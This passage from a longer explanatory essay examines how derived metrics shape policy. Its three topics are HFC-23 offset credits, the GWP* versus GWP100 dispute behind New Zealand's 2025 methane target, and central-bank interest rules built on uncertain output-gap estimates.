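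The first argument does not explain why Changshu Haike's waste rate fell when its credits stopped. It also relies on an average waste rate of 3.7 per cent for outside plants, which researchers had inferred from atmospheric and production data without measuring the plants themselves. *Ethically Bankrupt*, an Environmental Investigation Agency rebuttal published by Carbon Market Watch, disputes the second argument. It calculates that at €8 a credit and a waste rate of 2.88 per cent, credits brought in about €2,695 per tonne of HCFC-22, when the refrigerant's price in China was at a record €1,626 per tonne.

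The bank's third argument is much stronger. Most of the destruction probably would not have happened without the credits, and global HFC-23 emissions fell from 14,300 tonnes a year in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009. However, this dependence on credits also made it hard for the board to refuse them. Calel (2011), in a comment also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, models this as a game in which a company first decides whether to produce, and the board then decides whether to issue credits. If the board refuses credits once the plant is running, the company releases all its waste gas, so the board prefers to issue them. The company expects this and produces. The result holds even if the board knows the counterfactual baseline exactly, so a better estimate of the baseline would not by itself solve the problem.

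*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) examined whether the scheme did more good than harm. Some of the scheme's rules were conservative. The cut-off used each plant's lowest past waste rate, and the limits stayed fixed while demand for HCFC-22 grew, so plants destroyed some gas without earning credits for it. For 12 projects between 2006 and 2013, the paper compared credits with three guesses at what the plants would otherwise have emitted.

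| Emissions assumed without the scheme | Credited without a real reduction | Reduced without credit | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

The figures are in tonnes of HFC-23. Munnings and colleagues consider it likely that the two errors roughly cancelled out, as in the middle row. That row depends on a growth rate suggested by one expert. In the high scenario, each plant's emissions nearly triple between 2002 and 2013, which is hard to believe of existing factories. The best and worst results differ by about 42,000 tonnes, which is as large as the whole amount credited. All three scenarios also start from emissions in 2002, so they don't allow for the lower waste rates that two plants reached when they had no credits to earn.

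The scheme did better than its credits suggest, because they were calculated with an old, lower GWP. At the current value of 14,700, each tonne of HFC-23 actually kept out of the air represented about 26 per cent more CO2-equivalent than its credits did. With that value, the middle row becomes a net reduction of about 125 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and even the low scenario shows a slight net reduction. But this improvement came from a lucky error in the conversion factor, and a plant still earned more by making more waste, up to its cut-off.

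### Limits on emissions, and what the air shows

In 2011 the board reduced the maximum creditable waste rate from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. This was below the rate Changshu Haike had reached without credits, so producing extra waste there would no longer have been profitable. The European Union, the largest buyer, had already voted to ban HFC-23 credits from 2013. The price of the credits collapsed, and many companies threatened to release the gas again, much as Calel's model would predict.

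Governments then turned to direct funding and regulation. China built 13 new destruction facilities after a 2013 agreement with the Montreal Protocol's fund, and India ordered its plants to destroy HFC-23 in 2016. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. Under agreements with the fund, plants in Mexico and Argentina may emit at most 0.1 kilograms of HFC-23 per 100 kilograms of HCFC-22 they produce. This limit is a ratio, so a plant that makes more HCFC-22 may emit more HFC-23, but plants no longer benefit from making extra HFC-23.

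Emissions have fallen far less than these measures should have achieved. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated that the Chinese and Indian programmes should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Atmospheric measurements instead showed that emissions reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. The Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC 23* estimates emissions of 14,200 tonnes for 2023, 16 per cent below the peak of 2018 and 2019. That was about 1.2 per cent of the roughly 1,175,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 produced worldwide in 2023, twelve times the rate allowed in Mexico and Argentina. HCFC-22 plants are the largest known source of HFC-23 but not the only one, so their own rate was somewhat lower.

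*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* found that HFC-23 emissions in 2023 were five times the total countries reported for 2021. The researchers attribute 40 per cent of the emissions to eastern China, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Russia reports more than 1,000 tonnes a year to the UN climate convention and none to the Montreal Protocol.

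A limit on kilograms emitted gives companies no reason to make extra gas, but it gives them a reason to overlook leaks. Researchers who measured the air around a Chemours plant in the Dutch city of Dordrecht for seven weeks in 2022 estimated that it emitted 47 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, with a range of 36 to 55. The company had reported 10.4 tonnes for that year. The researchers' estimate excluded periods when the destruction equipment had broken down.

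## Methane targets: calculated warming or tonnes emitted

The companies that earned HFC-23 credits accepted the conversion to CO2-equivalent and changed how much gas they made. With methane, governments, scientists and farm lobbies argue over the conversion itself, because the same herd of cattle can count as a large source of emissions, a small one or even a negative one, depending on the formula. The argument has gone furthest in New Zealand, where farming produces around half of all greenhouse gas emissions and Parliament weakened the methane target in December 2025.

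### Why a fixed multiplier fails for methane

Methane lasts about 12 years in the air on average, compared with more than two centuries for HFC-23. After a century, less than a thousandth of a pulse of methane is left. The 100-year global warming potential (GWP100) therefore spreads a short, intense effect over a period in which the gas is mostly gone, and methane's GWP depends heavily on the period chosen. *Methane science and target review* (Shadbolt, Frame and colleagues, 2024) gives methane from living sources a GWP of about 80 over 20 years, 27 over 100 years and 7 over 500. Comparing temperatures at the end of a century, instead of the heat trapped during it, gives a factor of only 4 (*Transparent framework to assess the revision of climate pledges*, 2023). New Zealand's official emissions reports use a 100-year value of 28.

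Methane from a steady source eventually stops building up in the air, while CO2 keeps accumulating, and choosing a different period would not solve this larger problem. Suppose a new source emits 1 million tonnes (Mt) of methane a year. If methane has a 12-year lifetime, the air holds 9.7 Mt from that source after 20 years, 11.8 Mt after 50 and 12.0 Mt after 100, by which time natural removal matches the emissions. GWP100 treats this source as equal to a power station that emits 28 Mt of CO2 a year, which adds more warming every year it runs. If both sources then shrink, some of the methane's warming disappears, but the CO2 continues to accumulate at a slower rate.

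Dwyer (2025) reports in *What the ‘controversial’ GWP\* methane metric means for farming emissions* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, found that GWP100 overstates the effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of 3 to 4. The IPCC also found that GWP100 understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of 4 to 5 over the source's first 20 years.

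### Counting the change in emissions

Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford, and several colleagues devised GWP* ("GWP star") to correct this. A permanent rise in the yearly rate of methane emissions affects temperature much as a single large release of CO2 does, since both warm the planet to a higher level and roughly hold it there. GWP* therefore depends mainly on how emissions have changed over 20 years. Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, give the formula as

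> GWP* emissions = 4.53 × *E*now − 4.25 × *E*20 years ago

where *E* is a year's methane multiplied by its GWP100. The formula is the same as 4.25 times the change in *E* plus 0.28 times its current level. The small second part allows for the slow response of the climate, which is still warming because of past increases in methane. For tonnes of methane, the two multipliers come to 128 and 120 after rounding.

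| Methane a year, 20 years ago → now | GWP100 (Mt of CO2-equivalent) | GWP* (Mt of CO2-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| New source: 0 → 1.0 Mt | 28 | 128 |
| Steady: 1.0 → 1.0 Mt | 28 | 8 |
| Slow decline: 1.0 → 0.94 Mt | 26 | 0 |
| Faster decline: 1.0 → 0.8 Mt | 22 | −18 |

The first two rows match the errors the IPCC described, since 128 is 4.6 times 28, and 28 is 3.5 times 8. The third row shows the break-even rate, a fall of about 6 per cent in 20 years, or 3 per cent a decade. Researchers and farm groups describe methane emissions that fall at this rate as causing "no additional warming".

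In the last row, 128 × 0.8 − 120 × 1.0 comes to −17.6. The source still emits 0.8 Mt of methane a year, but under GWP* this counts as removing nearly 18 Mt of CO2 from the air. This is a fair description of the effect on temperature, because the amount of methane in the air from this source is falling, and so is the warming it causes.

Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstrating GWP*, tested the idea on a methane source in a simple climate model. Emissions started abruptly, stayed constant for 50 years, and fell steadily to zero over the next 50. The warming rose quickly at first and then slowly, and much of it reversed as emissions fell. Since warming from CO2 is roughly proportional to all the CO2 emitted so far, a good conversion from methane to CO2 should produce a running total that rises and falls with the warming. The totals below were calculated by applying the 2021 multipliers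 to such a source at 1 Mt a year.

| Years since the source started | Running total, GWP100 (Mt) | Running total, GWP* (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 560 | 2,560 |
| 50 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 2,100 | 1,080 |
| 120 | 2,100 | 600 |

The GWP* total rises, flattens and falls, as the temperature does. The GWP100 total is too low at first and never comes down.

GWP* is still an approximation. Smith and colleagues raised its multipliers by 13 per cent. The change improved the match with a climate model in a scenario where the world cuts emissions sharply, but worsened it where emissions stay higher.

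### Past emissions as an allowance

Because GWP* subtracts what a source emitted 20 years ago, it treats high past emissions as an allowance. If two countries' cattle each emit 1 Mt of methane a year, but one country's emissions have fallen from 1.25 Mt over those 20 years and the other's have risen from 0.75 Mt, GWP* gives the first −22 Mt of CO2-equivalent and the second +38 Mt. Yet cutting a tonne of methane would cool the planet equally in either country.

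TABLE, a group that publishes on debates about food, raises the same problem with individual farmers. Under this approach, a farmer whose great-grandparent built up the herd might pay nothing, while a newcomer with an identical herd would pay. Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London told Dwyer that GWP* is a good way to translate a path of methane emissions into CO2. But he warned that even very minor cuts would create credits for countries with high emissions if nobody allows for the starting point. As one alternative, he suggests applying GWP* to the whole world and giving each country a methane budget based on its population.

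Allen replies that people already treat CO2 this way. A country that grew rich by burning coal and then reaches net zero counts as climate-neutral, although the warming from its past CO2 remains. Shadbolt and colleagues make the same argument. Their argument is correct about temperature but weaker as a defence of steady methane emissions. A country at net zero has stopped adding CO2 and can undo its past warming only by removing CO2 from the air. A country with a steady herd maintains its past warming by continuing to emit methane, and could reduce that warming by emitting less.

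### How New Zealand set its number

New Zealand law has set separate targets for methane and other gases since 2019. It required net zero emissions of the other gases by 2050. For biogenic methane, which comes from livestock and waste, it required cuts from 2017 levels of 10 per cent by 2030 and 24 to 47 per cent by 2050. The 2050 range came from an IPCC table of global scenarios that limited warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC had warned that the figures did not indicate requirements, and none of the models behind them separated New Zealand from Australia.

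In 2024 the government appointed a five-person panel, chaired by the farmer and former climate commissioner Nicola Shadbolt, to work out what methane cuts would be consistent with no additional warming. For the panel, this meant that New Zealand's biogenic methane should contribute no more warming than it did in 2017. Instead of using GWP*, the panel ran a climate model called FaIR with and without New Zealand's biogenic methane and took the difference in temperature as the country's contribution.

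The methane cut New Zealand would need depended on other countries' emissions. If they cut fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C, New Zealand would need to cut its methane 24 per cent below the 2017 level by 2050. In the scenarios closest to current policies and pledges, it would need a cut of 14 to 15 per cent. If global emissions stayed high, it would only need to stay at its 2022 level, about 1 per cent below 2017. The break-even rate of GWP* gives a cut of about 10 per cent over the same 33 years, so the simple formula and the climate model give fairly similar results.

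New Zealand can cut its methane less when other countries emit more, because each extra tonne traps less heat when the air already contains a lot of methane. In the Science Media Centre's *NZ’s new targets to manage its methane emissions*, Laura Revell, a member of the panel, compares this to pouring water on a sponge that is already wet. The physics is sound for one country's contribution, but the rule would work badly if every country used it, because each one that failed to cut its methane would lower the cuts required of the others while total warming rose.

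The Climate Change Commission, the government's independent statutory adviser, recommended a very different target in November 2024, a cut of 35 to 47 per cent. It cited changes in the science of climate impacts, in global action and in what the present generation owes to later ones.

| Source of the figure | Cut by 2050 | Methane left in 2050 (Mt a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Law of 2019 | 24–47% | 1.03–0.72 |
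| Panel, scenarios near current policies | 14–15% | 1.17–1.16 |
| Panel, world limits warming to 1.5°C | 24% | 1.03 |
| Climate Change Commission | 35–47% | 0.88–0.72 |
| Law of December 2025 | 14–24% | 1.17–1.03 |

The government chose 14 to 24 per cent, which matches the panel's results for the middle and lowest global scenarios. The panel had not recommended a target because the government had not asked it to. The Ministry for the Environment's *Government Response to the Climate Change Commission Report* (2025) explains the decision mainly by what deeper cuts would cost farming, which earns most of the country's income from exported goods, and says the government considered the industry's views. New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* (2025) passed all three readings on 9 December and came into force eight days later. It also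 requires a review by the end of 2040 to consider what no additional warming would require by then.

### A target in methane, and how officials count it

The new law still states the target as a percentage cut in methane. The range came from a derived quantity, methane's modelled contribution to temperature, but the law expresses it in a quantity much closer to measurement. As a result, nobody has to rerun a climate model to see whether the country is on course, and a future government cannot meet the target by switching to a more convenient conversion factor. But the target doesn't adjust if the assumptions behind it turn out wrong. If the rest of the world starts cutting methane quickly, a 14 per cent cut would no longer prevent additional warming, but it would still satisfy the law.

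National methane totals are themselves estimates. Officials multiply the numbers of animals by emission factors based on measurements of New Zealand livestock. Shadbolt and colleagues put the uncertainty of the result at 16 per cent, while the reported fall in biogenic methane between 2017 and 2022 was only 1.2 per cent. But a constant error matters little to a percentage target, because it affects the starting year as well. When the panel raised or lowered the whole series by 16 per cent, its conclusions barely changed.

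An error that grows over time would matter more. If a feed additive reduces a cow's methane by 20 per cent, and officials assume that every farmer uses it when only half do, the official total for those farms would fall by 20 per cent, but their actual emissions would fall by only 10 per cent. The Ministry for Primary Industries requires field trials and auditable records of use before it counts such a technology. Scientists can also check the official figures by using methane readings at monitoring stations to estimate emissions upwind. On average, their national estimate differs from the official one by 3 per cent.

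### The scientific dispute and the dispute about fairness

In June 2025, 26 climate scientists from several countries wrote an open letter to New Zealand's prime minister, Christopher Luxon. They warned that a target based on no additional warming would set a dangerous precedent and create the expectation that high methane emissions could continue. The Irish Times reported their criticism in *Scientists accuse Ireland and New Zealand of using accounting trick* (2025). The scientists also accused the government of ignoring scientific evidence. Luxon dismissed them as "worthies", according to RNZ's *Climate change scientists accuse government of 'ignoring scientific evidence'* (2025).

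If the accusation of ignoring evidence refers to the modelling, it is the weaker part of their case. The panel's results agree well with earlier studies, and the experts Dwyer interviewed, including critics of GWP*, mostly accept that it describes methane's effect on temperature accurately. The remaining scientific uncertainties are how long methane will last in a changing atmosphere and how strongly it will trap heat. These could change the answer by several percentage points, but they do not explain the gap between 14 and 47 per cent.

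Most of that gap comes from the choice of goal. Luke Harrington, a climate scientist at the University of Waikato, told the Science Media Centre that cuts of 10 to 25 per cent would stabilise the warming from New Zealand's methane and that deeper cuts would reverse some of it. Harrington considers it a value judgement whether the country should stabilise or reverse that warming, and whether its past warming exceeds its fair share. Harrington would personally choose cuts of 25 to 35 per cent. Choosing 2017 as the reference year is also a judgement, since the IPCC does not specify a year for such a comparison.

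The Commission rejected the principle on similar grounds. RNZ's *Scientists fear weaker methane target signals wider retreat from climate action* (2025) reports its view that the principle offers no clear scientific answer to what the target should be. The Commission also calculated that for each percentage point taken off the methane target, New Zealand would have to avoid or remove another 36 to 44 Mt of CO2-equivalent, about half its gross emissions for one year, to prevent the extra warming.

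The reasoning behind GWP* gives almost the same figure. One per cent of the 2017 level is 0.0136 Mt of methane a year. Lynch and colleagues explain that a permanent change in annual methane emissions is equivalent to a single release of CO2 equal to the change × GWP100 × 100 years. Here that is 0.0136 × 28 × 100, or 38 Mt. So although a steady herd looks nearly harmless under GWP*, forgoing a permanent 1 per cent cut looks as harmful as emitting that much CO2. Allen told Dwyer that no metric determines what to do.

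David Frame, a physicist on the panel, offers a different argument for the weaker target. He told the Science Media Centre that the 2019 law assumed much faster global progress than has happened, and that New Zealanders have to ask what is reasonable for them when other countries do so little. This argument is also about fairness, but between New Zealand and other countries rather than between old and new emitters. But Frame was disappointed that the government also ruled out a price on farm methane. Harrington adds that a country willing to set its methane target by temperature should, for consistency, also bring forward its net zero CO2 date.

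### Who promotes which formula

Livestock groups could improve their score without changing their emissions or records by promoting GWP*, a formula that scores their existing emissions more favourably. Dwyer reports that Colin Woodall, head of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association in the United States, said in 2022 that the group was working with partners around the world to get everybody to adopt it. A year earlier, researchers at the University of California, Davis, had used GWP* to conclude that methane from American cattle had added no warming since 1986. One of the researchers, Frank Mitloehner, leads a centre there that gets almost all its funding from industry donations, according to the New York Times. Mitloehner says the funding is both public and private, and that this work has led farmers to accept the need for cuts.

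In New Zealand, three farm organisations paid for a 2023 study of the emissions cuts needed to avoid additional warming. Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *Measuring methane emissions* objects to farm groups using commissioned research to argue that the 2050 targets were too high. Allen and Godfray's *Methane, meat and metrics* discloses that Allen led a methane report for one of the three organisations, Beef + Lamb New Zealand. Allen later peer-reviewed the panel's work. Allen and Frame had also co-written *Climate metrics for ruminant livestock* (Allen, Lynch and colleagues, 2018).

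These connections are a reason to check the calculations, which hold up. The study funded by farm groups found that a middle scenario would require a 15 per cent cut by 2050. The panel also found 15 per cent, and a separate 2018 study found 10 per cent if global emissions were moderate and 22 per cent if they were lower. Industry's influence is easier to see in the question the government asked. It told the panel to find the cut consistent with no additional warming since 2017, and excluded the fairness of that goal from the panel's remit. An accurate answer was always likely to be lower than the existing target.

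In Ireland, which also has many cattle, the official climate advisory council has recommended a similar goal for carbon budgets. The Irish Times reports that an international study led by Colm Duffy of the University of Galway found that such goals let rich countries with high emissions avoid cutting them and shift the burden to others.

### Separate targets for each gas

Many people on both sides of this dispute agree that methane should have its own target. Allen and Frame's briefing for the Oxford Martin School recommends one because a separate target makes the effect on temperature clearer. The panel pointed out that no conversion formula is needed if policy treats the two gases separately. The Commission kept the separate methane target when it recommended a deeper cut.

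Konstantin Weber, Reto Knutti and Cyril Brunner, climate scientists at ETH Zurich, make the fullest case for basing methane targets on calculated warming in Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026). They compare converting methane emissions into equivalent CO2 to asking how much spaghetti equals a chicken, because the answer depends on whether you care about calories, protein or cost. They propose instead that a government set a limit on peak global warming, take its existing CO2 target as given, and then calculate the smallest methane cut that keeps warming within the limit. They find that without methane cuts, warming would peak above 1.85°C even under the most ambitious national net-zero targets.

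Like New Zealand's approach, this method uses a climate model to turn a temperature goal into a cut in methane. Weber and colleagues start from a limit on global warming, whereas New Zealand's government started from how much the country's methane contributed to warming in 2017. A limit on global warming doesn't give any country credit for its past emissions, but governments still have to agree on how to divide the cuts.

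Separate targets remove the freedom to cut whichever gas is cheaper. That freedom is worth less than it seems for gases with such different lifetimes, because replacing cuts in one with GWP100-equivalent cuts in the other can leave the planet warmer or cooler for decades.

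## Interest rates: the output gap or published growth figures

Much of New Zealand's methane dispute was about the goal, whereas central banks mostly agree that theirs is low, stable inflation with high employment. A central bank's main control is a short-term interest rate. Raising it discourages borrowing and spending, which slows inflation but reduces employment. Economists disagree about which numbers a bank should use to set it, and have tested the options in models of the economy and on historical records.

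### The output gap and the Taylor rule

Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential. A gap of −4 per cent means idle workers and factories, so the central bank can cut its rate with little risk of inflation.

Potential output depends on productivity, the workforce and how well workers match the available jobs. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it from the trend in past output or from a model. They also have to estimate the natural rate of unemployment, the rate at which inflation stays steady. Under a rule of thumb called Okun's law, each percentage point of unemployment above the natural rate goes with an output gap of about −2 per cent, or −3 per cent in the version economists used in the 1970s.

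In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the interest rate, now called the Taylor rule:

> interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The first 2 is the assumed normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, and the second is the inflation target. The objective of a bank that follows the rule is to bring inflation to 2 percent and the output gap to zero.

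*Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, 2009) gives Taylor's own figures for 2009, when inflation was 1 per cent. With an output gap of −4 per cent, the Taylor rule prescribes an interest rate of 2 + 1 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5 per cent. With a gap of 0, it prescribes 2.5 per cent. A bank that believes the gap is −4 per cent when it is 0 therefore sets its rate 2 percentage points too low.

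Errors of that size are realistic. Another economist, Glenn Rudebusch, used a variant of the rule that year with an implied output gap of −7.7 per cent and twice the weight on the gap, and got an interest rate of −5.0 per cent.

### The 1970s with the figures officials had

Inflation in the United States began to climb in the late 1960s and got much worse in the 1970s. Judged by today's data, the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate well below the level prescribed by the Taylor rule for most of that time, which suggests that following the rule would have prevented the inflation.

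*Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) recalculated the rule for every quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1979, using only figures the government had published by that quarter. The rates it prescribed were close to those the Federal Reserve set.

Most of the difference came from the output gap. Compared with later estimates, the official figures overstated the slack in the economy by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and by more than 10 in 1975. Because the output gap had a weight of 0.5, the 1975 error alone lowered the prescribed rate by more than 5 points.

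The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, had expected potential output to grow by 4.3 per cent a year from 1970. That was reasonable after two decades of growth at 4.2 per cent, but output grew by only 2.8 per cent a year from 1970 to 1998. The council also put the natural rate of unemployment at 4 per cent, but the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the economy for Congress, now puts it at about 6 per cent. Under the version of Okun's law used at the time, that 2-point error would by itself misstate the output gap by 6 points.

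The figures for actual output were wrong too. Later data show 3 points more growth between the end of 1971 and the end of 1974 than the figures available in early 1975. Orphanides estimates that errors in actual output could account for as much as 5 points of the 1975 error in the gap. The first inflation figures were also more than a point too low for the two years before inflation jumped in 1974, and this error lowered the prescribed interest rate by another 1.5 points. Output and price indices are themselves derived quantities, which statisticians compile from many surveys and records and later revise, so a central bank can only choose between more derived and less derived numbers.

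A lasting error in the gap leads to lasting inflation. When the economy settles down, the interest rate after inflation returns to its normal level, so the last two terms of the Taylor rule must cancel out:

> 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × estimated gap = 0

If the true gap is 0 but officials keep estimating −6, inflation settles at 8 per cent. Under the rule, officials then have no reason to raise the rate, because the excess inflation exactly offsets the slack they wrongly estimate.

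This can happen without anyone gaming the measure. The new policy helped to break Goodhart's money equation, whereas here growth had slowed for other reasons and the estimates were slow to reflect the change.

### Did officials believe the official gap?

Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell dispute this account of the 1970s. They cite Taylor's argument that the council's estimates had become political and that serious analysts, including Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns, ignored them. They therefore looked for better estimates that officials could have made at the time. Research published by 1975 pointed to a natural rate of unemployment of about 5.5 per cent. Unemployment peaked at 8.9 per cent in spring 1975, so Okun's law gives an output gap of −3 × (8.9 − 5.5) = −10.2 per cent.

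| Estimate of the output gap | End of 1971 | Spring 1975 | Effect on the Taylor rule's rate in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | −6.7% | −16.2% | −8.1 points |
| Okun's law with research of the time | −2.4% | −10.2% | −5.1 points |
| Straight-line trend in output | −2.2% | −10.8% | −5.4 points |
| Congressional Budget Office, in hindsight | −1.3% | −5.0% | −2.5 points |

With the middle two estimates, the Taylor rule prescribes higher rates than the Federal Reserve set, so Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell conclude that it was not following the rule. They also find that it responded too strongly to the gap, because its behaviour fits a weight of 0.7 or 1.0, depending on the estimate, instead of Taylor's 0.5. When the estimated gap is −10 per cent, a weight of 1.0 lowers the rate by 5 percentage points more than a weight of 0.5 does.

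The historical record partly supports each side. At one point in a meeting in August 1970, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee was split six to six on whether to ease policy further. One governor argued for easing because forecasts implied a gap of 5.5 to 6 per cent by the following year, which matched the council's figures. The committee eased. But in 1976 the Federal Reserve kept its rate about 2 points above what the rule prescribed with the official gap. This was consistent with believing that the official gap was 4 points too large, and in January 1977 the government cut its estimate of potential output by 4 points.

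So officials probably trusted the council's figures more in 1970 than in 1976. But even the better estimates for 1975 were about twice the gap that appears in hindsight. A strong response to the gap also makes any error in estimating it more harmful, so the two explanations of the inflation add to each other.

### How much the estimates change later

The problem extends beyond the 1970s, which were an unusual decade. In 2002 Orphanides and Simon van Norden showed that economists' first estimates of the output gap are unreliable. A Federal Reserve staff paper, *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?* (Barbarino, Berge and colleagues, 2020), repeated the exercise with data from 1965 to 2018 and added newer methods. The table compares the first estimates with the final ones. A revision of 1.0 is as large as the gap's typical variation.

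| Method | Typical revision | First estimate had the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in output | 1.22 | 34% |
| Smoothed trend (Hodrick-Prescott filter) | 1.05 | 59% |
| Statistical model of output | 1.00 | 65% |
| The same model with unemployment added | 0.56 | 81% |

The first estimate of the output gap using the smoothed trend was little better than a coin toss at showing whether the economy was above or below its potential.

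Most of the revision to the output gap came from data for later quarters, not from corrections to data already published. When output falls, economists can't tell at first whether the economy is in a recession or its trend has dropped, and they need later quarters to find out. More accurate output statistics would not solve this problem, but unemployment data helps because unemployment usually rises in a recession.

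The Federal Reserve's staff also estimate the output gap, partly by judgement. Their typical revision fell from 1.85 in 1975–1997 to 0.49 in 1998–2013, when their first estimate had the right sign 92 per cent of the time. This improvement is the best evidence against the pessimistic view of 2002. But Barbarino and colleagues also find that the staff's estimates were relatively unstable in the three years before recessions began, when the bank most needed them.

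A stable estimate of the output gap can still be wrong, because no later measurement reveals the true gap and even the "final" figure is an estimate. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) reports that, even with decades of hindsight, estimates of the natural rate of unemployment in 1980 range from 6.2 to 9.8 per cent depending on the method.

### Steering by changes in unemployment

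Orphanides and Williams tested whether a central bank would do better without the estimate. They built a small model of the American economy from data for 1969 to 2002. Inflation in the model follows

> inflation = 0.54 × expected inflation + 0.46 × last quarter's inflation − 0.34 × expected unemployment gap + random shock

where the unemployment gap is unemployment minus its natural rate. A second equation makes unemployment rise when the interest rate, after inflation, is above its own natural level. Both natural rates drift over time, and the simulated bank sees only estimates of them.

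The researchers scored each rule by a loss, where lower is better:

> loss = 0.2 × variance of inflation around its target + 0.8 × variance of unemployment around its natural rate + 0.05 × variance of changes in the interest rate

The loss is calculated from the true natural rate, which the simulation supplies, but the rules cannot use that rate. The plasma controller on TCV was set up the same way.

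The rule that avoids natural rates altogether is called a difference rule:

> new rate = old rate + 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × change in unemployment

If inflation is a point above target and unemployment has fallen by 0.1 points since the last quarter, the bank raises its rate by 0.35 + 0.60 = 0.95 points. The rule needs no estimate of the natural rate because a constant error in that estimate would cancel out when the bank subtracts one quarter's unemployment gap from the next.

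Orphanides and Williams compared this rule with the Taylor rule and with a more flexible rule that responds to the previous interest rate, the estimated unemployment gap and the change in unemployment. The baseline error in the table has a standard deviation of 0.66 percentage points for the natural unemployment rate and 1.44 percentage points for the natural interest rate. Officials would face errors of this size if they used the correct statistical model, and typically twice as large if they used a wrong one.

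| Rule | No error | Baseline error | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor rule | 1.84 | 3.73 | 8.85 | 17.18 |
| Flexible rule, tuned for no error | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| Flexible rule, tuned for baseline error | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Difference rule | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

Underestimating the error is much worse than overestimating it. A bank that prepares for the baseline error when there is none has a loss of 1.40 instead of 1.23, or 14 per cent more. A bank that assumes perfect estimates when the baseline error is present has a loss of 4.71 instead of 1.40, more than three times as much. The rule tuned for perfect estimates moves the interest rate by 1.83 points for each point of the estimated unemployment gap, while the cautious version moves it by 0.23.

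Janet Yellen, a former Federal Reserve governor and later its chair, offers an explanation in a comment published with the paper. Under the rule tuned for perfect estimates, the economy can settle with inflation permanently off target. If officials underestimate the natural rate of unemployment by half a percentage point, inflation ends up about 3.5 points too high. The economy can't settle there under the difference rule, which keeps raising the interest rate every quarter while inflation is above target and unemployment is steady. The integral term in the EXL-50U plasma controller worked in the same way. Skogestad's self-optimizing control relies on the related idea of controlling a variable whose best value doesn't shift with the disturbances.

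### What a bank loses by ignoring the gap

The difference rule's success depends on how people form expectations. In the first model, people understand the rule and expect each rate change to last, so each change has a larger effect. Orphanides and Williams repeated the test in two other models.

| Model | Difference rule | Tuned flexible rule, no error | Baseline error | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
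| Expectations matter more | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.56 |
| Expectations hardly matter | 5.13 | 2.19 | 2.53 | 3.54 | 5.24 |

The flexible rule here is the version tuned for perfect estimates. In the last row, the difference rule's loss is more than twice the flexible rule's when the estimates are accurate or have the baseline error, and it is lower only when the error is three times the baseline. So a bank that ignores a reasonably good estimate can do much worse than one that uses it. Even in that model, the best rule responds less to the unemployment gap as the errors grow.

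Yellen also had a practical worry that a central bank which raises rates until it sees the economy slow can easily go too far, because rate changes take many months to have their full effect. When she joined the rate-setting committee in August 1994, it was raising rates and seemed likely to continue until it saw a slowdown. She found the Taylor rule a useful check because it pointed to a level of around 6 per cent, and the increases did stop there. A difference rule indicates only the direction and size of the next step. Yellen also called the overconfident rule "something of a straw man", since real officials revise their estimates when their forecasts fail.

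Jonathan Parker, the paper's other commentator, argues that economists should improve the estimates and then give them as much weight as their accuracy deserves. A small calculation by Orphanides and Williams shows how this works when a bank has to respond to something it measures with error:

> best response = estimate × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the revisions that Barbarino and colleagues found were independent of the true gap, a bank should respond to about 48 per cent of its estimate when using the smoothed trend and about 76 per cent when using the model that includes unemployment. It should respond less if it isn't sure how large its errors are. An engineer can reasonably do the same with a derived quantity, giving it partial weight instead of trusting it fully or leaving it out.

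### A rule based on growth

Orphanides (2024), in *Enhancing resilience with natural growth targeting*, promotes a simpler relative of the difference rule:

> change in interest rate = 0.5 × (forecast growth of nominal income − natural growth)

Nominal income is the value of the economy's output at current prices, so its growth combines real growth and inflation. Natural growth is the inflation target plus the growth rate of potential output. If the target and potential growth are both 2 per cent, natural growth is 4 per cent. If forecasters expect nominal income to grow by 6 per cent, the bank raises its rate by 1 percentage point that quarter.

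The rule still needs an estimate of trend growth. But Orphanides reports that errors in potential growth have been about a tenth as large as errors in the level of the gap. They also do less damage in the long run. Under this rule, the interest rate settles when nominal growth equals estimated natural growth, so

> inflation = target + estimated potential growth − true potential growth

With the council's figure of 4.3 per cent for 1970 and the 2.8 per cent that followed, inflation would settle at 3.5 per cent. That is above a 2 per cent target but below the 8 per cent that a 6-point error in the output gap produces under the Taylor rule.

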